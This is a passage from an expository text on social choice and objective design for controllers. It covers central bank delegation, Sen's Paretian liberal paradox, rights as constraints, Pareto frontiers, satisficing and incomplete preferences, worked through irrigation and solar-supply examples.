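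A different change to the objective avoids this drawback. Lars Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* recommends leaving the weight on output alone and giving the bank a lower inflation target. In the example, the bank would keep society's k of 0.5 but aim for inflation of −1 per cent. Its temptation to inflate adds 1 percentage point, so average inflation is zero, and it responds to shocks exactly as society would like. This reproduces the last row of the table, though the result does not fully hold if a fall in output tends to persist. In this simple model, telling the bank to aim for no more than normal output (g = 0) would work just as well.

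This kind of delegation needs a democratic justification. After a bad shock, Rogoff's banker leaves more people out of work than the voters would choose, and the voters cannot remove the banker at the next election. Fischer supports protecting central banks from political pressure but admits that this "accords ill with a general preference for democratic decision making".

Rogoff, in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, describes a legislature that complains about high interest rates and then reappoints the banker who set them. The legislature can be sincere both times. Before workers and firms set wages, it wants them to expect less inflation, but once wages are set, it would like inflation to be higher. Reappointing the banker is then a form of consent, like a smoker asking a friend to hide the cigarettes even though he may later beg for them back.

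The comparison works best when everyone is alike, as in the model. In a real economy, unexpected inflation helps borrowers and hurts lenders, and a slow response to a shock hurts people who lose their jobs much more than those who keep them. A legislature that mainly represents lenders could appoint a strict banker to serve their interests and describe the appointment as solving a problem of trust. Svensson's version is easier to defend on this point, because elected politicians can set the target in public and leave the bank to decide how to meet it.

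Some economists doubt that delegation is real, since a government that disliked the bank's decisions could overrule it. Rogoff takes this seriously but replies that changing the law takes hearings, debates and votes, and that people who benefit from the bank's decision will use every chance to delay. Even a short delay helps if unexpected inflation has only short-term effects. So the conflict between borrowers and lenders, which makes the banker's mandate harder to justify, may also give the banker enough independence to carry it out.

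## Rights, limits and several objectives in place of one sum

A binding promise of zero inflation stops a central bank from doing what would best serve its objective at the time, but the limit helps society reach its own objective. People also want limits on controllers for other reasons, for example because someone has a right to something or because two aims are too different to add together.

### What utilities leave out

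Most of the rules so far rely on welfarism, the view that only people's utilities should affect how outcomes are ranked. Shilov and colleagues explain that, on this view, once a designer knows each person's costs, every other feature of an outcome is irrelevant.

Sen's objection to welfarism compares two ways of making a poor person better off. Suppose the poor person has a utility of 4 and a rich person has 10, and a change moves them to 8 and 7. The government could bring this about by taxing the rich person and giving the money to the poor one, or by letting the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that a welfarist must rank the two equally, because the utilities are the same.

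The philosopher R. M. Hare called examples like this fantastic, since no real persecutor gains enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang replies that the persecutors need not feel very strongly if there are enough of them. If each victim loses 1,000 units and each persecutor gains 1, persecution raises total utility once there are more than 1,000 persecutors per victim. Harsanyi would have excluded the malicious pleasure, but a controller can do that only if it has information about people's motives as well as their utilities.

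### Two readers and one book

Rights can conflict even with the Pareto principle, the mildest value judgement so far. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) gave an example with two people, usually called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather make Prude read it.

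| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 1st | 3rd |
| Prude reads it | 2nd | 1st |
| Lewd reads it | 3rd | 2nd |

Suppose each person has the final say over their own reading. Lewd wants to read the book, so "Lewd reads it" must rank above "nobody reads it". Prude doesn't want to read it, so "nobody reads it" must rank above "Prude reads it". But both people prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the Pareto principle requires that order. These rankings form a cycle, so whichever outcome a planner picks, one of the principles ranks another outcome above it.

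Sen proved that a procedure cannot avoid this for every combination of preferences if it respects the Pareto principle and gives at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each. Comparing utilities between people avoids Arrow's impossibility but not Sen's, because any rule that respects the Pareto principle must rank "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it", however strongly Prude and Lewd feel.

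The conflict arises only when people care about each other's private affairs. Chang notes that it would disappear if the Pareto principle counted only people's wishes about their own lives. But a planner who used that version would sometimes choose one outcome when everybody preferred another.

### Trading a right away

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to give up their rights. Prude could then agree to read the book if Lewd agreed not to, and both would get an outcome they prefer. Defenders of his proposal think a liberal should welcome the bargain, because freedom of contract is an important liberty.

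Sen objected that "the axe in the Gibbard system falls invariably on personal rights" and never on the Pareto principle. He also doubted that Lewd could make sure Prude really read the book. Chang accepts that this is a practical difficulty, but thinks it doesn't show that the bargain would be bad if it could be enforced.

Sen added that either person might refuse the bargain because they believe people should choose their own reading. Chang argues that in that case they don't both prefer the bargain, all things considered, so the Pareto principle doesn't favour it. Sen could restore the conflict by defining utility as happiness, since both might be happier with a bargain that one of them refuses on principle. But Chang sees little moral force in a Pareto principle that overrides what people want, all things considered.

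Gibbard's reply is convincing if Prude and Lewd sign a contract, but less so if a library computer works out both rankings and issues the book to Prude without asking. The outcome and the utilities could be the same in both cases, so a function of utilities cannot distinguish an agreement from a planner's prediction that people would agree.

Others tried to avoid the conflict by narrowing the idea of liberty. The economists Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham saw no general presumption in favour of free choice where one person's choice affects another's welfare. Sen (1971) replied that their narrower principle never requires anything that the Pareto principle doesn't already require. It would protect someone's freedom to read a book or wear a dress only if nobody objected, and he called it an "empty box".

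More recently, some hoped that the conflict might ease if the theory allowed people to understand the same events differently. Mapping Ignorance, a science website, reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can still arise under that condition.

### Which principle comes first

Robert Nozick argued that people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and that society may choose only among the possibilities that remain. Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, which leaves a planner nothing to decide. Nozick also distinguished respecting rights from minimising violations of them, because minimising violations could justify violating one person's right to protect two other people's.

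The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that anyone who gives fairness weight of its own must sometimes favour a rule that makes everyone worse off. Suppose two plans for the canal give every farmer the same utility, but only the first keeps a promise to a farmer who has since died. Someone who values the promise for its own sake prefers the first plan. Now suppose the second plan also gives every living farmer an extra penny. If that person still prefers the first plan, they favour a plan that leaves every living farmer a penny worse off.

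Chang replies that a theory of fairness can contain several principles and put the Pareto principle first. Fairness then matters only when people's preferences conflict, which is when an authority most needs it. The penny still outweighs the promise, but the promise could help to decide between two farmers who want the same water. This theory violates the continuity condition, because a penny is enough to reverse the ranking of the plans. Chang thinks the condition is too restrictive, and dropping it to keep both principles seems reasonable.

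### The price of a guarantee

Engineers usually write a right into a controller as a constraint, a limit the controller must respect before it optimises anything. In the solar example, where x_A + 2x_B may not exceed 12, the largest total supply is 11, from the plan (10, 1). If the authority guarantees that B can supply at least 3 units, the best remaining plan is (6, 3), with a total of 9. Each extra unit for B takes two units from A, so the total falls by one. Economists call this rate of loss the constraint's shadow price.

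Some economists would conclude that the guarantee is a hidden trade-off. Someone who sets it at 3 units, rather than 2 or 4, seems to judge that B's third unit is worth at least two of A's and that B's fourth is worth no more than two.

No single weight on B's units would reproduce the guarantee. The weighted sum is largest at (10, 1) for any weight below 2 and at (0, 6) for any weight above 2. At exactly 2, those two plans and all the plans between them tie. But an operator who counted each of B's first three units as 2.5 of A's, and any further unit as 1, would also choose (6, 3).

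This operator and one who guarantees the 3 units behave differently if, for example, the cable deteriorates and each of B's units uses more of the line.

| Capacity used by each of B's units | No guarantee | Operator who trades | Operator who guarantees B 3 units | Total lost per unit guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (10, 1) | (6, 3) | (6, 3) | 1 |
| 3 | (10, 0.67) | (10, 0.67) | (3, 3) | 2 |
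| 4 | (10, 0.5) | (10, 0.5) | (0, 3) | 3 |
| 5 | (10, 0.4) | (10, 0.4) | Impossible | – |

The operator who trades gives up on B's 3 units once each one means a loss of more than 2.5 units for A, but an operator who regards them as B's right would not take them away because A's loss had grown. Every constraint that affects the result means giving something up, and the authority should know how much. But someone who accepts that loss has not necessarily weighed it against a benefit, and would not necessarily abandon the right if the loss grew slightly.

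People can refuse a trade-off at one exchange rate without refusing it at every rate. When each of B's units uses 4 units of capacity, B's guarantee leaves A with nothing, and many people who supported it at first would want an exception. If A has the same guarantee, the line can honour both only while each of B's units uses at most 3 units of capacity. Beyond that, somebody has to decide whose guarantee takes priority, and calling both guarantees rights doesn't settle the choice.

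Guarantees also have practical advantages. B can borrow money against 3 guaranteed units, and can check whether the operator has kept to the limit. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that boundaries can be more robust than optimisation under uncertainty, disagreement or corruption, unless too many people push against them.

### Keeping the objectives separate

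An authority can also avoid combining its aims into one score. An engineer can remove any plan if another is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. The remaining plans form the Pareto frontier. If there are too many plans to list, the engineer can fix B's supply at some level, find the most A can supply, and repeat for other levels. For the solar owners, this traces a line from (10, 1) to (0, 6).

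Kloumann and Tygert point out that choosing between the points on the frontier is the question of fairness. The engineer may also have influenced the answer before the authority sees it. Suppose farmers in the irrigation scheme would pay the £10,000 a year for the fish ladder and screen. The table gives the results in thousands of pounds a year.

| Plan | Farmers' gain | Town's loss | Fishery's loss | Combined loss downstream |
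|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert 80% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Divert 60% | 90 | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Divert 60%, with ladder | 80 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Divert 40% | 70 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Divert 20% | 40 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If the engineer plots the farmers' gain against the combined loss of the town and fishery, the ladder plan beats the 40 per cent plan, because the farmers gain £10,000 more for the same combined loss. If the two losses are counted separately, the 40 per cent plan stays on the frontier, because the town loses £10,000 less under it. Combining the losses to simplify the chart therefore removes a plan that the town would prefer. Separating more groups avoids this, but usually leaves the authority with more plans to choose from.

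Another approach is to rank the aims strictly, so that a lower aim matters only when plans tie on every higher one. If the board puts the fishery first and the farmers second, the ladder plan and the 20 per cent plan tie on the fishery's loss, and the ladder plan wins because the farmers gain more. But if the ladder plan cost the fishery £1 more, the board would have to choose the 20 per cent plan, even though it would leave the farmers £40,000 worse off.

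Strict priority works better for aims that can be fully met, such as supplying everyone with enough drinking water, because the board can then move on to the next aim. The board must still choose the order of the aims and how precisely to measure each one. If it rounded the fishery's loss to the nearest £1,000, the extra pound would no longer matter.

A third approach is to look for a plan that is good enough. According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for the economist Herbert Simon, people who run firms know too little about the consequences of their decisions to find the best option, so they must settle for a satisfactory one. Simon called this "satisficing". In its simplest form, the decision-maker sets a threshold for each aim, examines options one at a time, and stops at the first that meets every threshold. If none does, they can lower a threshold.

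Suppose the board wants the farmers to gain at least £60,000 and neither the town nor the fishery to lose more than £20,000. Two plans qualify, and an engineer who starts with the largest diversion and works down the table will stop at the ladder plan, while one who starts at the bottom will stop at 40 per cent. The order of search therefore determines whether the chosen plan favours the farmers or the town, perhaps without anyone noticing. The thresholds are also value judgements, and they can lead to waste. If 2 units each were good enough for the solar owners, an operator could stop at (2, 2), although (6, 3) is better for both.

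### Problems without an agreed objective

All these methods assume that people agree on what the problem is. In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and planning at Berkeley, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that public problems are usually "wicked". A wicked problem has no clear statement and no test for whether someone has solved it, unlike a "tame" problem such as one in chess. People who disagree about the cause of a wicked problem will look for different solutions.

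On the river, the farmers may see a shortage of water, the fishers may see too many crops that need heavy watering, and an economist may say that water is too cheap. Each description suggests a different objective and different plans. Rittel and Webber also stressed that planners cannot experiment freely, because a large public work changes people's lives irreversibly. They thought planners should work out the problem and its solution at the same time, through argument among the people involved.

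This is a strong objection to letting an optimiser design an irrigation scheme. It is weaker against automating the gates once people have agreed how to share the water, because that task is fairly tame until something important changes. Calculation can also help people who disagree about what the problem is. The farmers and the fishers could both learn from the table that the ladder would save the fishery much more than it costs.

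Kloumann and Tygert argue that a single score should not be the sole objective of any sophisticated algorithm that deals with people, though they allow it for simple tasks such as guiding a robot vacuum cleaner. One of their arguments is a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 billion for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 billion, a 10 per cent chance of $2 billion and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2 billion to an 11 per cent chance of $1 billion.

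No utilities can explain both choices if people maximise average utility. With the utility of nothing set at zero, the first choice implies that 11 per cent of the utility of $1 billion is more than 10 per cent of the utility of $2 billion, and the second implies the reverse. This is good evidence that people do not always maximise average utility. It is weaker evidence against a single score, because someone who makes both choices may still rank all gambles consistently, and a different formula could represent that ranking.

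Kloumann and Tygert also argue that one number is not enough by citing a result from statistics that they find bizarre. Suppose someone has equally noisy measurements of three unrelated quantities and wants to minimise the total squared error. Willard James and Charles Stein showed in 1961 that letting each estimate depend on all three measurements gives a smaller total error on average than estimating each quantity separately, whatever the true values are.

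The James–Stein method works well for someone who cares only about the total error. But it can make an individual estimate less accurate on average, which matters if the three errors affect three different people. This objection is much the same as B's complaint about the plan (10, 1), which has the largest total because B supplies so little.

As an alternative to a single score, Kloumann and Tygert recommend prohibitions, quick reactions to problems, and trusted judges who settle conflicts case by case. They compare this to a doctor who keeps many test results within normal ranges and decides which matters most for each patient. A single score can also let priorities vary with circumstances, as Bray's did for inflation and spending. Judges have the advantage of being able to respond to cases nobody foresaw, but someone has to appoint them, and two judges may balance the same interests differently.

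### Whether every consistent choice has an objective

Defenders of a single objective reply that if an authority can rank its options without going in a circle, an analyst can represent the ranking with numbers, as ordinal utility does for one person. The authority then behaves as if it were maximising those numbers, whatever method it used to rank the options. The reply covers even an authority that respects rights, because the analyst can give a very low number to any plan that violates one.

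For a finite list of options this is correct, but the numbers describe whole plans and need not depend only on people's utilities. The authority also can't use them to produce the ranking, because they are derived from it. Likewise, nobody could decide what to do by using a function that equals 1 for what actually happens and 0 for everything else, though Kloumann and Tygert observe that anything can be said to maximise such a function.

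A single score cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. For example, someone who compares universities on three criteria, and prefers whichever wins on two of them, may prefer Princeton to Stanford, Stanford to Yale and Yale to Princeton. A single score can also fail when one aim has strict priority over another, even though these preferences don't run in a circle. If both aims can vary continuously, every level of the first needs its own range of scores to leave room for the second, and the number line cannot hold that many separate ranges. A controller that rounds its measurements avoids this second problem.

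Incomplete preferences are harder to deal with. Suppose a new reservoir would bring farmers £50,000 a year but flood an old burial ground, and the board finds neither building it nor leaving the site alone better. If the board thought the two options were equally good, an extra £100 a year should make it favour the reservoir. If the £100 makes no difference, the options are not equally good, and the board's preferences are incomplete. The philosopher Joseph Raz used this kind of test to identify incommensurable values, which cannot be measured against each other.

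When the board is waiting for a survey of the site, it is plausible that one option really is better and the board doesn't yet know which. This is less plausible when the board knows all the relevant facts and still cannot compare crops with respect for the dead. Hall and colleagues require the social ranking to compare every pair of outcomes, so somebody must fill any gaps before their method can start.

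The board may still be able to compare some options. Perhaps it would flood the burial ground for £100,000 a year but not for £20,000. An analyst could represent this with several objective functions that value the burial ground at different amounts between £30,000 and £90,000 a year, and call one plan better only when it scores higher on every function. At £50,000 a year, flooding scores higher on some functions and lower on others, so neither plan counts as better.

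The board must still choose. If it keeps the burial ground, an observer may infer that it values the site at £50,000 a year or more. If it later floods a similar site for £40,000, no single value fits both decisions, though each was reasonable given that range.

Defenders of a single objective warn that such a board can harm itself. Suppose it gives up a reservoir worth £50,100 a year to keep the burial ground, then gives up the burial ground for a reservoir worth £50,000 a year. It found each exchange acceptable, yet it ends up £100 a year worse off. The board can prevent this by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. Its choices then depend on its past decisions, but it never has to put a single price on the burial ground. An analyst could find a function that fits the whole sequence, but only after seeing what the board chose.

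An automatic controller needs its instructions beforehand. If the software accepts only one value and an engineer enters £60,000, the controller will decide every case between £30,000 and £90,000 by a judgement the board never made. The engineer could instead have the controller act only when every value in that range gives the same answer and refer other cases to the board.
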